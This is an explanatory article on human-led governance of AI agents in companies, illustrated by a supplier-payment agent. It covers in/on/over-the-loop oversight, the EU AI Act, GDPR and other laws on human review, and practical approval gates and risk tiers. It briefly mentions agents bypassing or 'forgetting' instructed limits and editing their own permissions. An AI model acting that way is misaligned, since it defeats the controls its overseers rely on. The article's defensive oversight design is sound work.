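# Human-Led AI Governance in Companies and How It Differs from Automated Oversight

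## What does it mean for AI governance to be human-led?

AI governance is the set of rules, roles and checks by which an organisation decides how its people may use AI and who is responsible for the results. Much of it is ordinary office work, such as keeping a list of approved tools, having a committee approve or reject projects, and having someone read a sample of the output each week. When AI systems only produced text or scores for a person to read, that reader was a natural safeguard, because nothing happened until they acted on the output.

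AI agents remove that pause. An AI agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools such as files, programs or payment systems. Each action, such as running a command or sending a message, is a tool call. Definitions vary. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), which Singapore's infocomm and media regulator, IMDA, wrote for companies, defines agents by some degree of independent planning, deciding and acting over multiple steps towards a user's goal. It also separates an agent's action-space (which systems it can reach, and whether it can change them or only read them) from its autonomy (how far it chooses its own steps), so an agent that plans freely may still be unable to change files or make payments.

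In human-led AI governance, named people set the limits on an AI system, decide the high-stakes cases, can stop the system, and answer for the result. They don't have to review every action. This is a broader idea than either human or automated oversight. Human oversight means that a company assigns people to monitor the system and intervene to prevent or limit harm. In automated oversight, software does the checking, and no person reviews the system's outputs or actions before they take effect.

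### One agent, three positions for the human

Suppose a manufacturer uses an agent to pay its suppliers. Invoices arrive by email. The agent opens each one, finds the matching purchase order, confirms that the goods arrived and instructs the bank to pay. Each step is a tool call, but only the last one moves money.

With a human in the loop, the agent prepares the payment but doesn't send it until an accounts clerk has compared the invoice with the order and clicked "approve". The point where the system has to wait is called an approval gate. *Beyond Autonomy* (2026) describes one in a working company system, where a tool call halts if its risk score passes a set threshold. The task then stays pending, even through a restart, until a person confirms it.

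With a human on the loop, the agent makes payments by itself. The clerk watches the outgoing payments on a screen and can block one or halt the agent.

With a human over the loop, the finance director sets the agent's limits in advance, and nobody checks individual payments. The agent may pay only suppliers on an approved list, only against a matching order, and never more than €10,000 at a time. Once a month, the director reads the totals, errors and complaints, and adjusts the limits.

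A clerk in the loop must approve each payment before it is sent, while a clerk on the loop sees a notice that the payment will leave in ten minutes unless someone stops it. The difference is easy to miss on a screen. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) argues that the two designs differ in kind, although older scales of automation place them at adjacent levels. Without the human in the loop, the process produces nothing, whereas the human on the loop can redirect a process that runs anyway. A simple test is to send the clerk home for the day and see whether payments still go out as usual, which they will only if the clerk was on the loop.

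The timing of human review also matters. A clerk who checks an AI agent's payments at five o'clock, before the bank releases them, can still stop a bad one, but if the check waits until the next morning, the clerk can only change what the agent does in future.

Writers disagree about whether "over the loop" is a separate position. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) lists it beside the other two, while Baum and Laux count setting limits in advance as part of "on the loop". The label matters less than Baum and Laux's condition that the person must be able to inspect what the system did and revise the limits accordingly. If nobody can revise a cap, it is just a design choice, and it is little more than that if a director could revise it but never reads the monthly figures.

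Human-led governance of AI agents resembles the way people have long managed other people. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) draws on Peter Drucker's account of delegation, in which a manager sets goals and constraints, leaves the subordinate to do the work, and then assesses the result. The paper argues that the comparison holds only up to a point. A human subordinate picks up unwritten expectations from training and colleagues, and the manager can ask whether he or she has understood them. An experienced clerk knows to hold back payment from a supplier with whom the company is in dispute, even if no rule mentions it. An AI agent has no such background, so the manager has to write the expectation down in a form that the agent can follow and the manager can later check.

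Most companies will mix the positions. IMDA describes four levels of human involvement:

- The human reviews and approves every action.
- The agent needs approval at significant steps, such as making a payment, and the human can take over at any time.
- The agent needs approval only at critical steps or failures, such as a payment above a preset amount.
- The agent needs no approval, though someone may audit its actions afterwards.

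If the manufacturer lets its agent pay invoices of up to €2,000 on its own but has it send larger ones to the clerk, then the clerk is in the loop for large payments and, at most, on the loop for small ones. The director who chose the limit is over the loop for both. Whether a human is in the loop therefore has a useful answer only for a particular action, not for the system as a whole.

Requiring human approval seems to be the usual choice for now. Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) agreed almost unanimously that a human in the loop is the current default, and many expected a shift to a human on the loop as confidence grows. One, from the energy industry, described a future in which "we can incrementally release the human". A participant from defence surveillance was an exception, because national law there requires human responsibility for lethal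 decisions however good the technology becomes. The interviews recorded expectations and did not measure how fast companies are actually reducing human involvement.

### Where the phrase came from

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces the term "human in the loop" to three fields that used it differently, which explains part of the confusion about it today. In aviation, the human was an operator who had to keep an automated system from doing unintended harm. In the debate over autonomous weapons, the human was the person who authorised a consequential act. Bonnie Docherty's 2012 report for Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a human must start the action, may abort it, or plays no part. In machine learning, the human supplied training data, for instance by labelling the examples a model was least certain about. A user who clicks "approve"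 on an agent's request may now be guarding against accidents, giving permission and supplying feedback for the next round of training, all at once.

The phrase "human in the loop" is also used for systems in which people still make the decisions themselves. *A Decoupled Human-in-the-Loop System for Controlled Autonomy in Agentic Workflows* (2026), which draws on work by Natarajan and colleagues, proposes calling these "AI-in-the-loop" systems. The manufacturer would have such a system if its software only flagged suspicious invoices and the clerk made every payment by hand. The main danger then would be that the clerk misreads the software or trusts it too much, but if an agent makes the payments, the main danger is that it takes wrong actions. Two companies that both report a human in the loop can therefore face quite different risks.

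### Who sets the rules, who checks, who answers

The term "human-led" combines three questions that are better treated separately: who sets the rules, who checks each action, and who answers for the result. The positions of the human mostly concern who checks each action. The table shows the invoice agent under four arrangements.

| Arrangement | Who sets the rules | Who checks each payment | Who answers for the result |
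|---|---|---|---|
| Clerk approves every payment | Finance director | Clerk, before the money leaves | Finance director |
| Clerk watches and can block | Finance director | Clerk, as payments go out | Finance director |
| Software blocks payments that break the rules | Finance director | Software | Finance director |
| Clerk approves, but nobody has written a policy | Nobody in particular | Clerk | Unclear, and in practice perhaps the clerk |

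In the third arrangement, a program compares every payment with the purchase order and the supplier's recorded bank details, and blocks any mismatch. No person sees a payment before it leaves. But the director chose the rules, decides what happens to unusual or very large invoices, can switch the agent off, and has to explain herself to the board if money goes astray. That company is human-led, although its routine checking is automated. The fourth arrangement has a person at every approval step, but it is much harder to call human-led because no one has set limits for the clerk to apply and no one above the clerk has agreed to answer for the outcome.

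Senior staff do most of the rule-setting. In IMDA's illustration, board members, executives and department heads set the goals for agents, their permitted uses, the limits on their data access and how problems are escalated. Product teams then build, test and monitor the agents within those rules, and the employees who use them report faults and follow the usage policies. Legal duties also apply and vary by country and use.

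IMDA holds that the organisations that deploy agents, and the humans who oversee them, remain accountable for what the agents do. Baum and colleagues give a philosophical reason for this. They argue that whoever sets an agent's limits owes an explanation to the people it affects, even if that person was not at fault, because he or she had the opportunity to take precautions before the agent acted. This explains why the director is still morally answerable for the payment she never saw, though a court may well divide legal liability differently.

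Oversight that involves no people at all is rare, because somebody wrote the rules that the software applies. Even the "out of the loop" category in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) allows a human operator to give the machine some initial guidance. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) extends the loop across a system's whole life, from requirements and design to operations and governance, and by that definition a human is nearly always in it.

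Human-led governance depends mainly on having people who decide the hard cases, can stop the system, and are named as accountable for it. Writing a rule once is not enough, because every automated system would then count as human-led and the term would be useless.

### A working definition of human oversight

*Beyond Procedural Compliance* (Xie and Cullen, 2025) argues that major laws and ethics guidelines call for effective human oversight but do not define it as a distinct capacity that people can develop. The fullest account of what this work involves came out of a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a computer science centre in Germany. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines human oversight as deliberate human activity that aims to sufficiently reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system's operation and output,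 and they intervene when professional judgment, established criteria or the law calls for it. Oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe.

"Deliberate" means that someone has assigned the job and trained the person who does it, so a colleague who happens to notice a wrong payment is not evidence of oversight. Because the test is reduced harm, an organisation chart is not enough to establish that a company's oversight is effective, and someone has to find out what the reviewers actually stop.

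Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into at least three layers. Real-time oversight deals with single outputs before they do damage, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-written report on one patient or the clerk blocks one payment. Systemic oversight looks across many cases and changes the system or the way people work with it. People who check invoices one at a time may not notice that the agent has been misreading one supplier's new layout for two months, but the pattern shows up in the totals. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. For example, patient reports might lead a hospital's compliance officer to order that a model be retrained. Information has to move between the layers, because a clerk who keeps blocking the same error can protect the company's money but probably cannot repair the agent, and needs a way to pass the problem to someone who can.

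They also distinguish three levels of effectiveness, each more demanding than the one before. Handover means that a person takes over when the AI fails or reaches the limit of its competence. For example, a clerk pays an invoice by hand when the agent cannot read the scan. Error detection is harder because the agent may give no sign that anything is wrong, so the clerk has to notice without help. Synergy is the hardest level. The person must correct the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, well enough that the person and the AI together do better than either would separately. At this level the clerk's own mistakes count too, because blocking sound invoices out of caution leads to late fees and loses the goodwill of suppliers.

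These layers describe roles, and one person may hold several. Mitchell and colleagues see this as normal for people who work with agents, who want the task finished and must also judge whether each step is safe. Baum and Laux add that someone whose click keeps the process running is part of that process, which makes it harder to step back and oversee it. They suggest placing an independent overseer at another layer when the front-line reviewer cannot be independent. They also say that a person who approves everything without real judgment is not an overseer. This kind of nominal review can happen even at a well-designed approval gate.

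Adding people does not necessarily fix weak oversight. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for documenting who oversees what, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, two people formally shared the oversight role, and filling in the template revealed a risk that neither would take responsibility. They also warn of an illusion of control, in which an organisation makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it. A clerk who has an "approve" button but no access to the purchase orders is in that position.

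## What does the law require of the people who oversee AI?

Most of the law on human oversight would not apply to the manufacturer's invoice agent, because it only pays suppliers. Stricter rules apply if the same company uses AI to decide which job applicants to interview. The AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, treats this use as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, gives CV-sorting software as an example of a high-risk use, along with exam scoring, credit scoring that can deny someone a loan, and AI in robot-assisted surgery.

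For high-risk systems, the Act requires the provider, which develops the system, to design it so that people can oversee it effectively (Article 14). The deployer, which uses the system in its work, must find and equip those people (Article 26). Neither article requires a person to approve every output, so a human on the loop can be enough, except when the system identifies people remotely by their faces or other biometric data.

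These duties don't apply yet. Under a July 2026 amendment, they start in December 2027 for uses such as hiring and in August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Until then, a European company that lets software reject applicants faces more legal risk from an older data protection rule on automated decisions.

### The five abilities in Article 14

Suppose the manufacturer buys a system that scores each applicant from 0 to 100 and assigns a recruiter to oversee it. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 14* lists five things the provider must enable her to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate.

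The person overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, and to monitor it well enough to detect anomalies. Much of this depends on information that only the provider has, such as how the system scores applicants with foreign degrees or career gaps. If the system starts rejecting everyone from one university, she should be able to notice and suspect a fault.

The overseer must be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong. This is the weakest of the five requirements. A provider could arguably meet it with a warning in the manual, but a person who knows about the bias can still have it, and Article 14 does not require anyone to measure whether the warning works.

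The recruiter must be able to interpret the output correctly. A score of 62 might predict how well an applicant will do the job, or it might only measure how closely the applicant resembles people the company hired before. If she mistakes one for the other, she will misuse the score even if the software works as designed. Article 14 mentions interpretation tools, which could include a display of the parts of a CV that raised or lowered the score.

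She must be able to ignore or reverse a particular score, and to decide not to use the system at all in a given case. If accepting a score takes one click and rejecting it takes a written explanation to a director, she formally has these powers, but it is hard to see how the provider and the company could call the arrangement effective.

Finally, the overseer must be able to halt the system "in a safe state", using a stop button or a similar procedure. What counts as safe depends on the task. For example, a hiring system that rejected everyone still in the queue when someone switched it off would probably not meet this requirement.

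The provider can build the necessary oversight measures into the product, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. The measures must match the risks, the system's autonomy and the context of use. This standard is flexible enough to cover both a hiring tool and a surgical robot, but it sets no numerical limit that a recruiter could cite if her employer expects her to check 300 applicants an hour.

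### Two people for a biometric match

Article 14 does put a human in the loop for remote biometric identification, which means identifying a person, typically at a distance, by comparing a face or other physical feature with a database. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

A second reviewer adds little if each reviewer assumes the other has checked properly, which was the risk in Gaube and colleagues' hiring case. The word "separately" in Article 14 should help, but the article does not specify whether the second reviewer may see the first one's answer before giving their own.

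The rule also has a large exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where it doesn't apply if it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can deprive someone of their liberty.

*Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, includes the conditions under which police may identify people in public spaces in real time. A court or an independent authority must authorise each use, either in advance or, in urgent cases, on a request made within 24 hours. Nobody may make a decision with an adverse legal effect on a person based solely on the system's output. Article 26 contains a similar ban for police who run the identification afterwards, for example on recorded footage.

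### Whom the deployer must assign

A provider can supply a stop button but can't make sure that anyone feels able to press it, so that responsibility falls to the deployer. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to assign oversight to people who have the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support".

A recruiter who has never seen the system's instructions lacks the training the Act requires, and one whose manager reverses every objection she makes lacks the required authority. The Act doesn't define support, but it presumably includes enough time, access to the applicants' files, and someone to call when the scores look wrong.

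Article 26 adds several duties that help the overseer or make her work visible:

- The deployer must use the system according to its instructions and monitor how it runs.
- If there is reason to think that the system presents a risk as defined in the Act, the deployer must suspend it and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.
- It must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, as far as it controls them.
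- An employer must inform workers and their representatives before it uses a high-risk system at the workplace.
- People about whom the system makes or assists decisions must learn that the deployer is using it.

The logs may matter most for oversight. Depending on what the system records, they could show that a recruiter approved 200 scores in ten minutes, which is better evidence that the review was nominal than any job description.

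Deployers are otherwise free to organise their own staff and resources. Neither article limits a reviewer's caseload or sets a minimum share of wrong outputs that the reviewer must stop. The Commission has to publish guidelines on applying both articles, which may settle some of these points.

### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council of the EU's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) set the new dates. The high-risk rules apply from 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring, credit scoring and biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by the product legislation in Annex I. The lawmakers said they delayed the rules because late technical standards and unprepared national authorities had made compliance costlier than expected. The regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 26.

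High-risk systems already in use before the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. If the manufacturer begins using its applicant-scoring system in early 2027 and never significantly changes its design, Article 14 may never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

The regulation also narrowed what the Act covers directly. It moved machinery to a list of products whose oversight requirements are to come from separate legislation instead of Article 14. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit the Act's requirements, including human oversight, where product law already gives equal or better protection. A company that puts AI into a machine will therefore need to read the machinery rules as well as the AI Act.

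The AI literacy duty still applies, but in a weaker form. From February 2025, Article 4 required providers and deployers to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. They now have to take measures that "support the development" of literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Lawmakers said the stricter duty didn't suit every kind of company and especially burdened smaller ones.

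This change affects the accounts clerk more than the recruiter. Once the high-risk rules apply, Article 26 will still require the recruiter who oversees a hiring system to be competent and trained. Only the general duty in Article 4 covers the clerk who watches the invoice agent, and an employer could probably meet that duty with a modest course.

### "Solely automated" decisions in data protection law

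The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied since 2018 and covers systems whether or not they count as AI. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. A rejected loan is a standard example, and a rejected job application very likely qualifies too.

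Such decisions are lawful only when they are necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person has given explicit consent. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their view, contest the result, and demand that a human intervene. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as health information.

Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so it doesn't apply if a recruiter makes the decision and the software only advises her. To prevent companies from adding a person just to avoid the rule, the EU's data protection authorities adopted guidelines in 2018 which say that a company can't escape it by fabricating human involvement. Under the guidelines, the person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely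 applies the computer's result without influencing it doesn't count as human involvement.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this reasoning in a 2023 case about drivers whose accounts Uber had deactivated on suspicion of fraud. Uber argued that its employees had taken part in the decisions, but the court found that their involvement was little more than symbolic and treated the decisions as automated.

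The EU Court of Justice closed a different gap in December 2023, in the SCHUFA case (C-634/21). SCHUFA is a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks. A bank had turned down a loan applicant because of a poor score, and the applicant asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA gave only general information and maintained that it merely supplied a number and the bank made the decision.

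If the court had accepted that, the applicant could not have got an explanation from either company, because SCHUFA, which knew how the score worked, would not have made a decision, and the bank couldn't explain the score. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision when a third party "draws strongly" on it to enter into, carry out or end a contract. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

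So a human signature at the end of the process may not help if the real decision came earlier. The vendor that scores the manufacturer's applicants could likewise fall under Article 22 if recruiters nearly always follow its scores. The court didn't set a percentage at which reliance counts as strong, so later cases will have to settle that.

In November 2025 the Commission proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package known as the Digital Omnibus. Under the amendment, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, objected that automation could become lawful simply because a company had built its business around it. The counterargument is that the current test is unclear, since a human could in principle make almost any decision, though slowly and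 at greater cost.

For now, the 2018 wording of Article 22 applies. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that the proposed changes appeared to be missing from an early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states' governments. EDRi, the digital rights group for which Domínguez de Olazábal works, welcomed their removal. The Council settled its negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Society for Computers & Law's summary of that position, *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules*, describes changes to several parts of the GDPR but doesn't mention Article 22. In late November, the European Parliament still had to adopt its own position before the talks could proceed, according to Gen Temizer Erdogan Girgin's *Two-Minute Recap Data Protection Law Matters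 Around The Globe* (2026).

### Britain, California and Colorado

Britain inherited Article 22 from the EU and rewrote it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, and ministers can make regulations on what counts as meaningful involvement. The new rules took effect in February 2026.

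The Act also made automated decisions easier to use. Unless sensitive data is involved, a British company no longer needs one of the three special justifications. It must instead tell people about the decision, let them respond to and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. A company therefore gains less from adding a token reviewer than it would in the EU, because the rule it avoids is milder.

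The UK data protection regulator has said in its guidance on AI that reviewers should weigh up and interpret the system's recommendation, consider all the available input data and take other factors into account. They also need the authority and competence to go against the recommendation, and their involvement has to be active, not just a token gesture.

California has put its test into binding regulations. The state's privacy agency regulates technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making in areas such as lending, housing, education, employment and healthcare. Technology does so if a business uses its output to make a decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must:

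- know how to interpret and use the output;
- review and analyse it, together with any other relevant information;
- have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

If the reviewer fails any of these conditions, the business must notify people in advance, explain the decision on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. The regulations took effect in January 2026, and businesses that were already using such technology have until 1 January 2027 to comply with this part. California's list is narrower than Article 14 and does not require a stop button, but it is easier to check because an investigator can ask a recruiter to explain a score and identify the last score she overruled.

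Colorado's AI Act, passed in 2024, took another approach. It covered systems that were a "substantial factor" in an important decision about a person, such as one on employment or lending, even if a human made the final choice, so a company couldn't have avoided the law by adding a reviewer at the end. The Act also let people appeal an adverse decision and, where technically feasible, have a human review it. But the legislature postponed the Act's effective date from February to June 2026, and lawmakers later debated a replacement. The 2024 text is therefore more useful as an example of how to draft such a law than as a guide to what the state requires of companies today.

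### The reward for a human step

Several of these rules impose a strict duty when software acts alone but remove it when a person takes part. The table compares what the person must do with what the organisation gains.

| Rule | What makes the human step count | What the organisation gains |
|---|---|---|
| Article 22 GDPR | The reviewer has authority and competence to change the decision and considers all relevant data | The limits on solely automated decisions don't apply |
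| UK Act of 2025 | The reviewer's involvement is meaningful | The safeguards for automated decisions don't apply |
| California's regulations | The reviewer can interpret the output, analyses it with other information and can change the decision | No duty to give notice, explain or offer an opt-out |
| Article 50 of the AI Act, for published text | A knowledgeable person examines the substance, and someone holds editorial responsibility | No AI label on the text |
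| Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act | The overseer has competence, training, authority and support | No exemption, because oversight is itself the duty |

Suppose 5,000 people apply to the manufacturer. The recruiter needs about 83 hours to review their scores if she spends a minute on each, and about seven hours if she spends five seconds. Either way, the names, times and approvals on record look the same unless someone checks the timing closely. If nobody notices the difference, the company gets the same legal benefit from both reviews. The quickest way to obtain the exemption is therefore to have the recruiter review the scores without exercising judgment, though this doesn't prove that many companies cheat.

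Article 6 of the AI Act exempts a system from high-risk status, even if its use is on the Annex III list, when it poses no significant risk. For example, a system may qualify if it only looks for unusual patterns in assessments that people have already completed and isn't meant to influence them without proper human review. The provider must document why the system qualifies, and authorities can ask for that documentation. Systems that profile people can't qualify, which probably excludes most software that scores job applicants.

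Article 50, the Act's transparency rule, applies to everyday office work and has been in force since 2 August 2026. Organisations must label AI-generated or AI-altered text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. They are exempt if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for it. The exemption appeals to the many communications departments that would rather not label their reports as machine-written.

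The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) give the most concrete account so far of what separates real review from nominal review. One or more people with relevant knowledge and professional judgment must deliberately examine the substance of the text and, at a minimum, check the facts. Spell-checking, automated review, quick approval without engagement, and the mere existence of an editorial policy do not count as real review.

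In one example, a listed company can put an AI-generated sustainability report on its website without a label if professionals in a relevant function, such as compliance, have reviewed it. In another, a website can't claim the exemption from labelling because a second AI system edits its articles and a human only corrects the grammar. If someone uses AI to make a substantive change after the editor has signed off, the exemption no longer applies, and the new version needs another review or a label.

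The guidelines also call for making the name and contact details of whoever holds editorial responsibility easy to find. This makes a token approval riskier, because a reader who finds an invented statistic knows whom to ask. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* puts the maximum fine at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

The regulators' tests are similar in most respects. They require a reviewer to understand the subject and the system's output, examine the evidence behind that output, and be free to reach a different result. They give little guidance on how much time the reviewer needs, how often she should disagree, or how an authority could tell from outside whether she used her judgment. A recruiter who agrees with every score might be rubber-stamping, or the system might be right. To find out which, someone would have to insert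 some wrong scores and see whether she catches them, which none of these laws expressly requires.

### Guidance that nobody has to follow

Much of what companies cite when they describe their AI governance isn't law. The European Commission's guidelines on Article 50 of the EU AI Act are non-binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. Companies will follow the guidelines anyway, because the authorities that impose fines are likely to consult them first.

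The AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards institute NIST published in 2023, is voluntary and doesn't lead to a certificate. It organises the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage. It recommends that organisations define who does what when people and AI systems work together, and that they define, assess and document their oversight processes. It leaves organisations to choose which decisions need a person.

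ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from the same year, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits through which an organisation controls its use of AI. An outside body can certify that a company meets them. The certificate shows that the company has such a system, but not that a particular recruiter reads the CVs or that the company complies with the AI Act. Under the Act, a presumption of compliance comes from following European harmonised standards whose references appear in the EU's Official Journal. Delays to those standards were one reason for moving the dates.

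IMDA's framework for Singapore is also voluntary. It deals more directly with agents than the AI Act does, and would apply to the invoice agent. It sets out roles and levels of human approval, and advises companies to add technical controls, inform and train users, and check whether human approval still works as reviewers grow used to the agent.

Voluntary guidance can gain legal force when a statute refers to it. Colorado's 2024 Act gave companies a possible defence if they followed NIST's framework or ISO/IEC 42001 and had found and corrected the violation themselves. The EU's approach is milder. Companies that sign its code of practice on AI-generated content can use it to show that they comply with the labelling rules, while those that don't must prove compliance another way and may receive more requests for information.

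The White House Accord of September 2026 is a set of voluntary commitments by AI companies. On 3 December the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments concern companies that develop AI or supply its chips, so they don't give the manufacturer's recruiter any new powers or its job applicants a right to a human decision.

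## How does a company set up human-led oversight?

Laws and voluntary frameworks leave most of the practical arrangements to the company. The manufacturer still has to decide who looks at which invoices, what happens when that person is on holiday, and who may switch the agent off outside working hours. The order of the work matters because a company has to know which systems it has before it can assign owners to them, and has to decide which actions are dangerous before it can sensibly choose where to require approval.

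### Listing the systems and naming their owners

A company starts by listing the AI systems it uses, a list many managers probably assume they already have. One AI leader interviewed by the consultancy Deloitte (2026) for its annual AI survey had discovered that their company had no clear inventory of its tools and models, because teams had built them without central tracking.

A list of software purchases will miss the agents that employees build themselves and those that vendors add to products the company already uses. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook produced with the consultancy Capgemini, suggests requiring formal approval for employee-built agents once they connect to company systems, work across teams or take actions with serious consequences. For vendors' agents, an IMDA case study describes the default at the drug company MSD, where an agent that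 comes with purchased software may act only inside that software.

The list should show what data each system can read, what it can change and which model it runs on. Several agents often share a model, and the Forum warns that a flaw in that model can affect all of them at once. IMDA also recommends giving each agent its own identity in the company's systems and tying that identity to a person or department. If the invoice agent logs in with the clerk's password, the bank's records will show its payments as the clerk's.

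While making the list, the company can also ask whether each task needs an agent. The Forum's test is whether the company can define success without specifying every step. If all the manufacturer's suppliers sent invoices in one format, an ordinary script could match them to orders more predictably than an agent could.

Every system on the list then needs a named owner. For the invoice agent, this is the finance director, because she runs the payment process and can change it. The head of IT would be a poor choice because he would be responsible for payments without having any say in whom the company pays. A committee would make it unclear who is responsible.

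### Sorting decisions by harm and reversibility

It makes more sense for an owner to sort an agent's actions by how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it than to label the whole agent "safe" or "risky," because the same agent takes both safe and risky actions. The invoice agent reads purchase orders, which changes nothing, and sends money, which the company may never get back.

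Dayos, a Singapore software company, set up human-led oversight when it replaced its IT help desk software with an agent. According to IMDA, Dayos scored every type of support request on how serious a mistake would be, how easily it could be reversed, and whether a person could realistically review each step. About 60% of requests, such as password resets, fell into the lowest-risk tier. The agent handles these without an engineer, and a reviewer audits a selection of them every two weeks. For another 30%, such as failed connections between systems, the agent proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. The agent doesn't touch the remaining 10%, which include security changes and software releases.

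Dayos built the platform it used, and the case study reports savings of $121,000 a year in licence fees but no error rates. Dayos's lowest tier includes requests for access to systems, which are easy to mistake for fully reversible. An administrator can withdraw access in seconds, but by then the person may have read confidential information, such as a salary file.

The test should therefore cover the consequences of an action as well as the action itself. If the agent overpays a regular supplier by €500, the supplier will probably deduct it from the next bill, but €500 sent to a fraudster is probably gone. A company that sorts payments only by size will miss this difference.

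Sorting can also limit the paperwork. MSD sorts its agents into five levels of autonomy, and those on the lower levels get a quick review. For the highest levels, the company is adding software that enforces its policies while the agent runs, and it won't allow that much autonomy until the software is in place.

### The invoice agent, decision by decision

Here is how the manufacturer might sort its agent's decisions. The amounts and deadlines are only examples.

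| Decision | Harm if wrong | Who acts | Who checks | If nobody responds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pay up to €2,000 to a known supplier, with a matching order | Small, and usually recoverable | Agent | Software before payment; clerk reads a sample each week | The payment goes out |
| Pay €2,000 to €10,000 to a known supplier | Moderate, and harder to recover | Agent prepares the payment | Clerk, before the money leaves | The payment waits, and the request passes to the clerk's deputy and then to the finance director |
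| Pay more than €10,000 | Large | Clerk, by hand | Finance director, before the money leaves | The payment waits |
| Change a supplier's bank details | Possibly every later payment to that supplier | Clerk, after phoning the supplier | A second employee | The old details stay, and payments to that supplier stop |
| Change the agent's own permissions | Possibly the loss of every other limit | Security team | Finance director and risk manager | The permissions stay as they are |

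The last column shows what happens if the clerk goes home for the day, so he is in the loop only where a payment stops if he doesn't respond. IMDA recommends refusing an action by default when supervisors are unreachable, or when an agent tries something that no approval policy covers. For payments, this usually costs only a late fee. The same rule would be dangerous for a system that shuts down overheating machines, because refusing the action would leave them running.

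The €2,000 limit isn't enough by itself. If fifty fake invoices for €1,900 each reached the agent with matching orders, they would pass under the limit and cost the company €95,000. The manufacturer could add a daily limit, such as €20,000, after which the agent has to wait for the clerk. The Forum also suggests spending caps and rate limits, although mainly to control what agents cost to run.

A fraudster who poses as a supplier and emails a new account number can collect every payment that follows. The change of bank details looks harmless because it moves no money itself, and the agent is badly placed to catch the fraud because the email may be its only evidence. The clerk therefore has to phone the supplier on the number already on file, not the one in the email.

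The agent's own permissions need the strictest control, because an agent that can edit them can remove every other limit in the table. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have. Under that rule, a clerk who isn't allowed to pay €50,000 can't authorise the agent to pay it. The Forum applies the same principle when one agent gives work to another, so the invoice agent can't pass on authority it doesn't have.

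### Approval gates, escalation and the stop procedure

Next, the company has to turn each row of the table into something engineers can build and staff can follow. The Forum recommends a register of "consequential events", its term for outputs or actions with a significant impact. Each entry gives the action, why it matters, whether anyone can reverse it, the checkpoint, the approver and the escalation path.

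An approval gate only works if the agent can't get around it. The weakest safeguard is to write "never pay more than €10,000" in the agent's instructions, because an agent may bypass or "forget" them, as IMDA notes. A limit in the bank's payment system still holds if an attacker manipulates the agent or it misreads an invoice. Before launch, someone should submit a test invoice for €12,000 and check whether the system stops the payment.

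Approvals also need to expire. In CodeBuddy, a coding agent made by the Chinese technology company Tencent, permission to edit files lasts for one session. A suspicious command can require fresh approval even if the user has approved similar ones before. Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong, authorises its payroll agent for one monthly run at a time. Each month, the human resources director must specify which employee records the agent may use and the largest total it may transfer.

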